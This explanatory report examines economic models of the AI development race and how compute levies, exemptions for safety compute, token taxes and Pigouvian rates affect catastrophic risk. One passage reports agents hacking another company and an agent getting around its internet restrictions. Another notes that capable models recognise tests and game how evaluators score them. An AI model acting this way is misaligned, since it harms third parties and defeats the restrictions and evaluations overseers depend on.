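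Even if developers restrained themselves voluntarily, they would start too late for the public, because they compare the danger only with their own profits. In the example, they would race at a 2% annual risk of catastrophe, which adds up to an 18% chance over ten years.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If developers can hide their progress for six months, one that cheats can race for that long before its rival reacts. In the example, it would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work and could keep it. When the danger lies between the two thresholds, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint lasts only if cheating is discovered quickly enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could speed up discovery. In their model, the companies themselves may benefit from this.

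### Whether more competitors help

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a conclusion closer to Gan's. It models developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each developer divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more developers, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

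They also find that, once there are enough developers, each will race even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose five developers, each worth $300 billion, compete for a $1 trillion prize, and the race has a 50% chance of destroying them all. Each has a one-in-ten chance of surviving and winning the prize, so it expects to gain $100 billion and lose $150 billion, which leaves it $50 billion worse off than if there were no race. But a developer that withdraws while the other four carry on at the same risk still expects to lose $150 billion and has no chance at the prize, so each stays in.

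Giving each developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of developers. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources can make a race between a few developers safer because each has more to spend on safety as well as speed. A tax on compute in a concentrated market could therefore make the race less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The economists also see merit in a publicly funded project that puts safety first, since it could make private developers more cautious.

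They are more optimistic than Gan about restraint by a single company. If one developer can credibly commit to going slowly, they expect its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, whether competitors slow down depends on the size of the prize, which nobody has measured.

Competition can instead increase spending on preventing ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI developer that supplies several competing businesses, each of which pays for the accidents its own chatbot causes. A business that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and takes customers from its rivals, so the businesses spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. But combined profit is a low standard because it leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Competition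 also cuts each business's sales, so adding competitors can lower total safety investment.

The developer that supplies the model may invest too little in reducing even these ordinary errors. Suppose a safety improvement would cost the developer $60 million and save the businesses $100 million. If the developer can recover only half of that saving through higher fees, it loses $10 million by making the improvement. The businesses would gain by jointly paying the developer more, but each bargains separately.

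Tsoy considers several remedies, assuming perfect enforcement. A minimum safety level raises investment if it is stricter than what companies would do anyway, but a very strict one could make businesses give up the model or drive the developer out of the market. Larger fines for accidents raise investment but reduce profits. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but they need funding and must go to whoever is doing the additional safety work. If the developer has already done so much that the businesses add nothing, a subsidy to the businesses may have no effect. The government could recover part of a subsidy to the developer by taxing the companies that benefit from it.

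Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes and has only one developer, so its result doesn't contradict the racing models. A business bears the losses from its own chatbot's mistakes, whereas a catastrophe harms every developer, whoever causes it. This fits Trout's view that competition does more to prevent frequent errors than rare disasters. A regulator that broke up a dominant developer might make products more reliable but also make the race more dangerous.

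### Pauses and promises in 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very difficult to restrain, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The following month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The racing models would predict such a change, because a developer gives up more by pausing when its rivals are close. Because the lead in AI ability often changes within weeks, the new condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing most of the time.

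Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training later in the year. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

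These pauses show that developers sometimes slow down alone. But a developer whose agents attack other companies has its own reasons to stop, because it risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Short pauses also barely reduce a developer's chance of winning. With Gan's figures, a developer that finishes two weeks after two evenly matched rivals has a 32.5% chance of the prize instead of 33.3%. One that followed the common rule alone would finish about four years after its rivals and have a chance of about 1%. The pauses of 2026 provide very little evidence about whether any company would accept that.

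In September Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing the growth of AI capabilities until safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a letter asking the American government to help develop the tools for such a slowdown. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris in June that companies may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics suspect that established companies want rules to keep out newcomers. Either motive would lead to the same public statements, so they are poor evidence of how much a developer would give up for safety.

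Promises are more valuable when others can check them. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. This could shorten the time a developer can race in secret, if its rivals learn what the evaluators find.

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, the race therefore stays as fast as before, though better safety work could still lower the risk. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a developer may learn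 nothing from it about what its rivals are doing.

The signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, and these meetings may themselves raise antitrust concerns. Gan thinks competition authorities should distinguish standards for safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Even a lawful agreement on speed would need monitoring, because a developer that secretly exceeded the limit while the others kept to it would improve its chance of winning the prize.

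## When a compute levy raises safety and when it lowers it

A compute levy meant to slow a race between AI developers makes safety work more expensive as well as capability research. Developers use compute to run a model thousands of times to test it for dangers, retrain it to behave better and monitor it with other models after release. A levy can therefore leave the world with models that are less capable but also less well tested. Whether that is safer depends on how quickly the danger grows with capability and how much the lost compute would have improved safety.

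### A contest for a prize

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. A developer that uses Xₚ units of compute on performance reaches a performance level of

p = B × Xₚ^β

If it uses another Xₛ units on safety, its safety level is

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how fast results grow with compute. If β is 0.5, for example, four times as much compute doubles performance. The last exponent, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves *s* unless the developer adds safety compute. If θ is zero, performance makes no difference to safety. θ could be negative for products such as driverless cars, which hardly anyone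 would buy if they were unsafe.

The safety level *s* is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so an *s* of 9 means a 90% chance that it doesn't. Any developer can cause a disaster in the basic model, but only the winner can in another version.

A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so a developer with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. The winner collects a prize unless a disaster occurs, in which case nobody collects it and every developer bears a disaster cost. Each developer chooses Xₚ and Xₛ to maximise its expected prize minus its expected disaster cost and its compute bill.

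Jensen and colleagues could not solve these equations in general. Instead, they had a computer repeatedly work out each developer's best reply to the other until neither could do better by changing. They checked every conclusion at many combinations of values, but a conclusion that held at all of them could still fail at others.

### The threshold for θ

Among identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher compute price raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, substitute the first equation into the second. Safety is then proportional to

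Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by *c*, its safety level is multiplied by *c*^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, that exponent is negative, so cutting both uses by the same proportion makes the developer safer.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the threshold at 1, and a levy cuts both uses of compute by 20%. If θ is 1.5, the exponent is 0.5 − 0.75, or −0.25, and the odds of safety rise by about 6%, since 0.8^(−0.25) is about 1.06. If θ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.25 and the odds fall by about 5%. A developer's 10% chance of causing a disaster would fall to about 9.5% in the first case and rise to about 10.5% in the second.

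The threshold also separates cases where safety needs a growing share of the compute budget from cases where it doesn't. In this example, doubling performance takes four times as much performance compute. If θ is 1.5, keeping the doubled model as safe as the old one takes eight times as much safety compute. Cheap compute is then dangerous, because a developer that increases both kinds of compute by the same factor ends up with a less safe model. If θ is 0.5, twice as much safety compute is enough, so the same proportional expansion makes the model safer.

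In practice a developer wouldn't cut compute for safety and performance by exactly the same percentage. When a disaster becomes less likely, the developer has less to gain from further safety work and moves some compute to performance. Suppose two identical developers each have a 95% chance of causing no disaster, and a disaster costs each of them as much as the prize is worth. The paper doesn't report this case, but solving the model for it shows that a 25% levy cuts total compute by about 20%. If θ is 1.5, the odds of safety rise by 2.7% and each developer's risk of causing a disaster falls from 5% to 4.9%. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 3.7% and the risk rises to 5.2%. Either change is small for a levy that would cost a developer with $8 billion of compute $2 billion a year.

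### What is known about θ

Nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risks, and the evidence on everyday safety is mixed. In 2023 Jensen and colleagues cited a few benchmarks on which safety improved steadily with compute, and a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as the models grew. If that held generally, safety might keep up with performance and a levy would be more likely to do harm.

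Three more recent papers, all from 2026, don't settle the matter. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) comes closest to measuring θ. It estimates how alignment changes with size in open models of up to 72 billion parameters, using a method fixed in advance. The estimated rates rise with size, so the largest models in the sample may be keeping pace even if the smaller ones are not. According to the paper, the number of parameters is also a poor proxy for capability. Most recent frontier open models use only some of their parameters at a time, and the sample includes no such models.

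*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) argues that the conflict between capability and alignment is a design choice. In five older families of small models, scores on different benchmarks moved in opposite directions as the models grew. Once divided by each model's width (roughly, how many numbers it uses to represent a word), the scores moved together in all five. But dividing two scores by the same number can itself make them move together, so the reversal is weak evidence that wider models would escape the conflict.

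*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a method that improves a model's behaviour with little loss of general ability. The method adds synthetic text to the model's initial training data and needs no new algorithm. This is encouraging evidence about the cost of safety at one level of capability. But a levy's effect depends on how fast that cost rises with capability, and the cost can be low today even if θ is high.

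There is some reason to expect a higher θ for catastrophic risks than these studies suggest. More capable models are better at recognising tests and exploiting how evaluators score them, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* notes that audits may detect a smaller share of failures as capability grows. If so, measured safety will keep pace with capability for longer than actual safety does.

The threshold also depends on α, which is low if safety progress comes mainly from time, staff and experience with released models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute. Doubling safety compute from 5% to 10% of the total then speeds up safety learning by about a fifth, whereas doubling capability compute speeds up capability research by 41%. With numbers like these, a levy would reduce capability more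 than safety knowledge. These numbers are assumptions, though, and compute would matter more if AI systems could do safety research themselves.

A levy on all compute could therefore raise or lower safety, depending on a number that is unknown. It probably has a better chance of reducing catastrophic dangers than everyday errors, but the evidence is too thin to justify a high rate on these grounds alone.

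### Developers that are not alike

A levy can also change which developer is ahead. If it exempts small companies or gives a favoured company a discount, some developers get cheaper compute than others. Jensen and colleagues model this as a subsidy to one of two developers.

As a subsidy pushes the favoured developer's compute price towards zero, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 100%. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer doesn't need to hurry and can put its cheap compute into safety. This result depends on the model's assumption that developers value performance only for beating their rival. A developer that also wanted a more capable AI system for its own sake, or for what customers would pay for it, would keep putting compute into performance.

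A smaller subsidy can reduce safety, even when it goes to the more cautious developer. In one example, one developer considers a disaster twice as bad as the other does. Halving the compute price for the less cautious developer produces more safety than halving it for the cautious one, at every value of θ shown. If the cautious developer gets the discount, its rival reduces safety to keep up, and the cautious developer's own safety work may not make up for that. If the less cautious developer gets the discount, its lead lets it spend more on safety, and the cautious one does not sacrifice much safety to catch up.

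This result is fragile. Making safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive made the cautious developer the better one to subsidise at high values of θ. The result also depends on why a developer is cautious. Suppose both developers would lose the same amount in a disaster, but one thinks safety is much easier to achieve than it is. Subsidising the more worried developer is then better if the gap in their beliefs is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. This no longer holds if the loser can cause one too.

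A regulator would seldom know all this about the companies it taxes, but it would more often know which of them is ahead. When one developer is twice as productive at performance work and θ is moderately high, a discount for the leader is the best policy in the model, because it takes pressure off the developer most likely to win. When θ is higher still, giving no discount is best. Exempting smaller developers can put more pressure on the leader, because cheaper compute for a laggard brings it into closer competition with the leader, according to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's own summary of the model. An exemption for start-ups far from the frontier would not do this harm, but one for the third- or fourth-placed developer might.

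The model fixes the number of developers, so it can't show what happens if a levy drives one out or cheap compute attracts a new one. The racing models suggest that the risk would fall if a developer left. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that extra resources can make a race between a few developers safer, which counts against a levy on those that stay. Developers in the model also choose only once, so it leaves out one of the main arguments for making compute expensive, that slower progress gives safety research more time to catch up.

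### Exempting safety compute

The obvious repair is to charge for capability compute and exempt safety compute. A 25% levy then makes an hour of capability work cost 25% more than an hour of safety work, and developers have a reason to change the mix as well as the total. The paper uses one price for both kinds of compute, but its equations can handle two. For the same pair of developers as before, they give these changes in the odds of safety:

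| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% levy on all compute | −3.7% | +2.7% |
| 25% levy that exempts safety compute | +3.8% | +8.5% |

With the exemption, the levy raises safety on both sides of the threshold, so the regulator no longer has to guess where θ lies. The gain comes from lower performance compute rather than extra safety work. If θ is 0.5, a levy on everything reduces safety compute by 17% and performance compute by 21%. With the exemption, performance compute still falls by 19%, but safety compute falls by only 3%. Because less capable models need less work to make them safe, developers don't increase safety compute.

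The exemption depends on developers labelling their compute honestly, and they would have a good reason not to. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on capability compute and owes $1.25 billion under the levy. If it reclassifies a tenth of that compute as safety, it saves $125 million without changing the work. Much of the work could plausibly go under either heading. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do harm and also easier to sell. Tools that trace why a model made a mistake help fix both dangerous behaviour and ordinary bugs.

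Developers' records aren't yet good enough to settle such disputes. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but Gan reports that this figure rests on best-effort labels from a single week. In the registration statement for its planned share sale, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says it doesn't assess that pool workload by workload. Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it is much harder to tell from outside what the training is for.

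Even if developers label their work honestly, real safety research can advance capability too. Gan also assumes, in some calculations, that a unit of safety compute adds as much capability as 0.2 units of capability research. If this effect is large enough, exempting safety work from the levy defeats the levy's purpose. With a 25% levy, a developer pays $1.25 for capability research that would have cost $1. Safety work then becomes the cheaper way to build a stronger model if $1 of it advances capability by more than 80 cents' worth of research. The limit is 50 cents with a 100% levy and 20 cents with a 400% levy, which matches Gan's assumption. A regulator that relies more on the levy to slow capability research therefore has to define safety more narrowly.

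A narrow definition of safety compute might include tests by outside evaluators, monitoring of released models and experiments that an independent panel has approved. These are harder to fake than a general "alignment" category, but developers would favour the listed methods over better ones that the regulator hadn't thought of. A partial exemption is a reasonable compromise. If safety compute is levied at half the normal rate, the developer in the example saves $62.5 million instead of $125 million by relabelling, though the incentive to do real safety work also shrinks.

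### Whether customers or research should give up the compute

Jensen and colleagues leave out the large amount of compute that developers use to serve customers. A regulator that wants more compute used for safety can design a levy to draw it from serving customers, from capability research or from both. Gan asks which source is cheaper. Gan's model has one developer, which starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% in serving customers. The model covers a takeoff period from the automation of coding to AI that outperforms top human experts.

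Taking compute from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay any models. Taking it from capability research protects current service but delays better models, as well as the day when research is finished and its compute can go to customers. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. In the baseline, a unit of compute taken from research reduces danger 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

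Whether the extra safety is worth the delay depends on how much of the freed compute customers could eventually use. If they could use all of it, their share would rise to 95% at the end and delay would harm them a lot, so taking the compute from them now would do less harm than slowing research. If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45% and slowing research would do less harm. The two options do equal harm when customers' final share is 63.5%.

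If the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the period, and all the extra safety compute comes from serving them less, the safety share of compute rises from 5% to 14.8% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51%, because early findings protect against everything that comes later. The best such schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5% halfway through the period. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These starting probabilities are scenarios, as they are in the racing model, and the ranking of the two sources of safety compute doesn't depend on them. By the same logic, a levy discount for safety compute would be larger at first and then taper off.

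The ranking depends on how much compute research already uses. If its share is above 64%, a cut in research causes so little delay that research should contribute whatever customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts show that paying customers received at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, which left at least 73% for other uses. Gan concludes that capability research should give up compute before customers do. But those other uses include free users, internal use and safety work, so research's share could be below 64%. Estimates of research's share at OpenAI fell from about three-quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025.

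How one values customer service matters even more. Gan assumes that service is worth the square root of its quantity, so four times as much is worth twice as much. If its value grows in proportion to quantity instead, the break-even share drops to 36.5% and the levy should fall on customers even if they could never use the freed compute. If value grows more slowly than the square root, the case for putting the levy on research instead gets stronger.

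If Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts is right, a safety levy should apply to training and experiments and exempt the compute that serves customers. A tax on tokens would fall mostly on serving customers, because their use generates most of the tokens. Gan doesn't model a levy, however. The regulator in the paper sets the shares by order, and the developer has no aims of its own. A real developer might barely respond to a modest charge. Anthropic says that customers have wanted more compute than it could supply, and Gan infers that the company values compute in research above the revenue it would earn by selling that compute. If an hour of computing is worth $4 to the company in research and $3 in sales, a levy of 50 cents an hour on research will raise money but move very little compute.

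### Penalties, rewards and audited discounts

A levy on all compute slows careful and careless developers alike. The charge could instead depend on how a developer behaves. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compare penalties for unsafe developers with rewards for safe ones. In their model, the incentives come from rival developers. A safe developer gives up some of its own speed to slow an unsafe rival, perhaps by reporting it to the press, or to help a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Jensen and colleagues, however, cite this research as a study of government taxes and subsidies.

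In the model, two developers compete for a prize so large that their other earnings hardly matter. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at speed *v*, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Two unsafe developers reach the prize *v* times as fast as two safe ones, but they would be better off both being safe if the probability of disaster is above 1 − 1/*v*.

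That isn't enough to make them choose safety. In an evenly mixed field, a safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, so it averages a quarter. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, so it averages three-quarters. It also finishes *v* times as fast, but then faces the risk of disaster. Safety is the better choice in this field only if that risk is above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

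With a *v* of 1.5, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without any incentive. Between the limits, they take risks even though both would gain from being safe, and this is where incentives help. Below 33%, fast and unsafe development is the better outcome in the model.

Han and colleagues find that penalties work under a wider range of conditions than rewards. A penalty can reduce unsafe development even if it slows the developer that imposes it as much as the one that receives it, while a reward helps only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. Safe developers that give no rewards also do better than those that do, so rewards remain rare unless somebody else pays for them. But if penalties greatly slow their targets and barely slow the developers that impose them, they also suppress fast development when the risk is below 33%. They therefore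 recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

This advice applies poorly to catastrophes. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it, which is why fast development can be worthwhile even at a 30% risk. If a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to ten times the value of the prize, the same calculation would make fast development worthwhile only at a risk below about 3%. Uncertainty about the risk would then be a much weaker argument for avoiding penalties.

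Jensen's results also fit the broader point that incentives should depend on conduct. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* describes price changes alone as not especially promising and suggests that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. The paper's model doesn't test such a discount.

Suppose two developers each owe a levy of $2 billion and can halve it by passing an audit. If each can pass by spending another $500 million on safety, both have good reason to, and neither gains an advantage. If only the more cautious one can pass, it pays less for compute than its rival, and the rival may cut safety further to keep up. The regulator should therefore set a standard that every serious competitor could meet for less than the discount.

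## What a compute levy is charged on and how its rate is set

A government setting up a compute levy has to decide what to count and how much to charge per unit. Both decisions depend on whether the levy is meant to raise revenue or reduce risk, and most of the public debate so far has been about revenue.

### Raising money or lowering risk

Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the compute tax as a once-fringe idea that is moving into the mainstream. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, also drawing on the Journal, gives two motives for the tax. One is to pay for social services and replace the income tax lost when AI takes people's jobs. The other is to slow AI development for safety, much as pollution taxes limit environmental damage.

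American politicians have mostly taken up the first motive. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other progressives have floated taxes on tokens and on data centres' energy use to spread the wealth of the AI boom (Bramwell, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*). Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill that would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts. Ramzanali's list of 34 taxes and Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), both published in October, survey the options. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

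A tax that raises a lot of money is unlikely to be the one that best reduces risk. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax which sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base. Suppose developers buy $100 billion of compute a year, and every 10 percentage points of tax cut their purchases by $5 billion. A 10% tax raises $9.5 billion and cuts purchases by only 5%. A 100% tax halves purchases and raises $50 billion, the maximum. At 180%, purchases fall by 90% and revenue drops to $18 billion. A finance ministry would never go above 100%, but a safety regulator would set the rate to match the harm, even if the tax raised hardly any money.

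The two aims also call for opposite exemptions. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would exempt sales to businesses from a token tax, so that the tax doesn't make production more expensive. The working paper behind that article (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) would also exempt AI development from any compute tax. A levy meant to reduce catastrophic risk would have to cover AI development, because much of that risk comes from building more capable models.

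### Five possible bases

| Levy base | Who pays | Who can measure it | What it discourages | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Data-centre owner | Chip makers, customs officers, auditors | Buying chips for any purpose | Keep the chips abroad |
| Electricity | Data-centre operator | The electricity supplier | All power-hungry computing | Move, or buy more efficient chips |
| Training FLOP | Developer | Developer and cloud provider | Large training runs | Train abroad, split runs, copy another model |
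| Inference tokens | Customer, through the developer | Developer, partly the cloud provider | Using models | Run a downloaded model |
| Revenue | Developer | Tax authority | Selling AI services | Bundle AI with other products |

A levy on chips taxes a stock, the equipment a company owns, while a token tax falls on a flow, the service that the equipment provides. Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxing the flow, at the point where consumers buy it, because a tax on the stock discourages investment. The choice also matters for safety, because under a chip levy owners pay the same whether their chips train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and they pay less per operation by keeping the chips busy. For example, if a chip costs $30,000 and its owner pays 5% of that each year, the levy is $1,500. That comes to about $12 per 10^20 FLOP if the chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second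 all year, and about $24 if it is idle half the time. The advantage of taxing chips is that they are fairly easy to count, because they are physical objects from a few manufacturers.

Electricity is easier still, because suppliers already meter it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a tax covers both training models and running them for customers, including in data centres that developers own. But it also covers other computing in the same building, such as film streaming and bank records, unless the government can separate out the electricity used for AI. Chips that do twice as many operations per kilowatt-hour would halve the charge for the same amount of computing without making any model safer.

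Training FLOP come closest to what a safety regulator wants to limit. No meter counts them, but an inspector can estimate them by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran. The count should include the experiments that lead up to a final training run, since a developer could otherwise reduce its levy by shifting more of its research into them. Faivre and Cen consider a simpler version, a sales tax on compute that companies rent from data centres. A large developer could avoid this tax by building its own data centre. Extending the tax to internal use would close that gap, but the government would then have to charge by the quantity of compute, because there is no sale price to tax when a company uses its own chips.

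Revenue is the best base for a government that only wants to raise money. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali, but a revenue tax would apply to them. A revenue tax is poorly aimed as a safety measure, because a developer would owe a lot for an old, harmless model that it sells to millions of people and nothing for a dangerous one that it spends billions on but never releases. Companies that add AI to search engines or office software could also dispute how much of their revenue comes from AI. Faivre and Cen suggest that whatever a company markets as AI should be taxable as AI.

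### How a token tax would work

The most detailed proposal for any of these bases is the token tax in *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026). Developers would pay the government a percentage surcharge on what they bill for tokens. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers by companies above a revenue threshold. Irwin and colleagues want to protect government revenue and living standards if AI displaces workers, and to give countries without AI companies a share of the proceeds. They don't present the tax as a way to prevent catastrophes.

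Tokens are an awkward unit to tax because the same sentence can contain more tokens in one language than in another, and each developer's software splits text differently. National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* points out that a less efficient model may also use far more tokens for the same task, so a business's tax would depend on which model it used. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that anyone can say what one token is, and warns that a tax without an identifiable base is in trouble.

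Irwin and colleagues propose checking a developer's reported token count in three stages. First, the cloud company would compare the count with its own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, with separate rates for different languages. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues concede that only the audits would work today, because developers can count the same text in several ways, swap one model for a cheaper one, or generate "reasoning" tokens that outsiders never see.

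Much of this difficulty disappears if the tax is a percentage of the bill. The tax authority then needs the invoice rather than the token count, as with any sales tax. A developer that inflates its customers' bills also owes more tax. The token count matters only if the government wants a fixed charge per token, or if customers pay a monthly subscription and the government wants heavy users to pay more.

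A token tax would not make a good safety levy, however accurately tokens were counted, because it applies only to models that have customers. A developer could train a far more capable model and use it internally for a year before the tax applied to it. The exemption for businesses would leave even more use untaxed, since a company that uses AI agents to write software would pay nothing.

### A rate equal to the expected harm

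A Pigouvian levy on training would charge for the expected harm that a training run does to others. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that costs outsiders $1 trillion. The expected harm is

$1 trillion × 1/100,000 = $10 million

The run uses a million units of 10^20 FLOP, so the rate is $10 per unit. If courts would make the developer pay $50 billion of the trillion, others would bear only $950 billion and the rate would be $9.50.

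To see whether $10 is a lot, one needs the price of the compute. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. The levy would then add 7%. But the rate moves in proportion to a probability that nobody knows:

| Added chance of a $1 trillion loss | Expected harm of the run | Rate per 10^20 FLOP | Levy as a share of compute cost |
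|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | $1 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $10 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $100 | 70% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $1,000 | 700% |

If experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe by a factor of a hundred, one may recommend a levy of 0.7% and another a levy of 70%. Developers would hardly notice the lower rate, while the higher would stop most training. Faivre and Cen recognise that the external cost is often unknown and accept a uniform approximate rate as second best. That works reasonably well if the true cost is within a factor of two of the estimate. For catastrophic risk, the government would in effect be choosing how much training it wanted and presenting that choice as a calculation.

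How much risk a run adds also depends on what other developers are doing. If a rival is about to finish an equally dangerous model, stopping the run may only delay the danger by a few weeks, so the run adds less than the model's total risk. But if every developer used that argument, the levy would charge none of them for a danger they create together.

### Why compute is a poor measure of danger

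Even if it is right on average, a flat rate per FLOP is accurate only if expected harm grows in proportion to compute. If expected harm instead grows with the square of compute, a flat rate that is correct for a run of 10^26 FLOP with $10 million of expected harm will be wrong for other sizes. A developer would pay $1 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times its expected harm of $100,000, and $100 million for a run of 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of its expected harm of $1 billion. A rate that rises with the size of the run would fix this, but nobody knows how steeply it should rise.

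Compute also doesn't measure how careful a developer is. Suppose two developers each train a model with 10^26 FLOP. One guards its model closely and adds a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of the trillion-dollar accident, while the other publishes its model without safeguards and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance. At $10 per 10^20 FLOP, each pays $10 million, so the careful developer overpays by $9 million and the careless one underpays by $90 million. Neither can lower its bill by being more careful, because the levy depends only on compute.

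Faivre and Cen consider a levy discount for models that do well on public safety tests, similar to the audited discount that Jensen suggested. They warn that developers may pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk much. Still, some adjustment for developers' conduct seems necessary, because a levy that only reduces compute may also reduce safety testing.

Some dangerous models need little compute. A small model trained on biological data could help someone design a pathogen, and a general model can become more capable after training if its developer gives it better tools or more time to reason. A levy on training would miss both, and a levy on all compute would charge very little for them.

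### How quickly a fixed rate loses its force

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which Irwin and colleagues use as an argument against FLOP taxes. If a developer halves the compute it needs to write the code for a website, its FLOP tax halves too, though the code replaces just as much human work. Similarly, a model that can help make a weapon is just as dangerous if it takes less compute to train.

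If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year, the requirement falls to (1/3)^5, or 1/243, over a five-year review period. At a fixed levy of $10 per 10^20 FLOP, the charge on an ability that first needed 10^26 FLOP would fall by 99.6%, from $10 million to about $41,000.

A third is close to the central estimate. In 2024 Epoch AI and researchers at MIT estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over five years that range makes a big difference:

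| Compute needed halves every | Compute needed after one year | Charge after five years on the same ability | Share of charge lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 19% | $2,400 | 99.98% |
| 8 months | 35% | $55,000 | 99.4% |
| 14 months | 55% | $510,000 | 95% |

A rate fixed for five years fails even if efficiency improves at the slowest pace in the estimated range. The estimate covers data up to 2023 and measures how well models predict text, so the compute needed for dangerous abilities may fall at a different pace. Researchers at MIT later traced most of the efficiency gain to methods that help larger models more, which suggests that large and small developers become more efficient at different rates.

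Total revenue from the levy might still rise, because developers use more compute each year. Gordon and Patel note that a compute tax's base shrinks as training becomes more efficient, but this assumes a fixed amount of training, and developers have so far responded to efficiency by training larger models. A government might see rising revenue and conclude that the levy is working, even though it would be charging a lot for the newest models and almost nothing for newly trained equivalents of the models that had worried it five years before.

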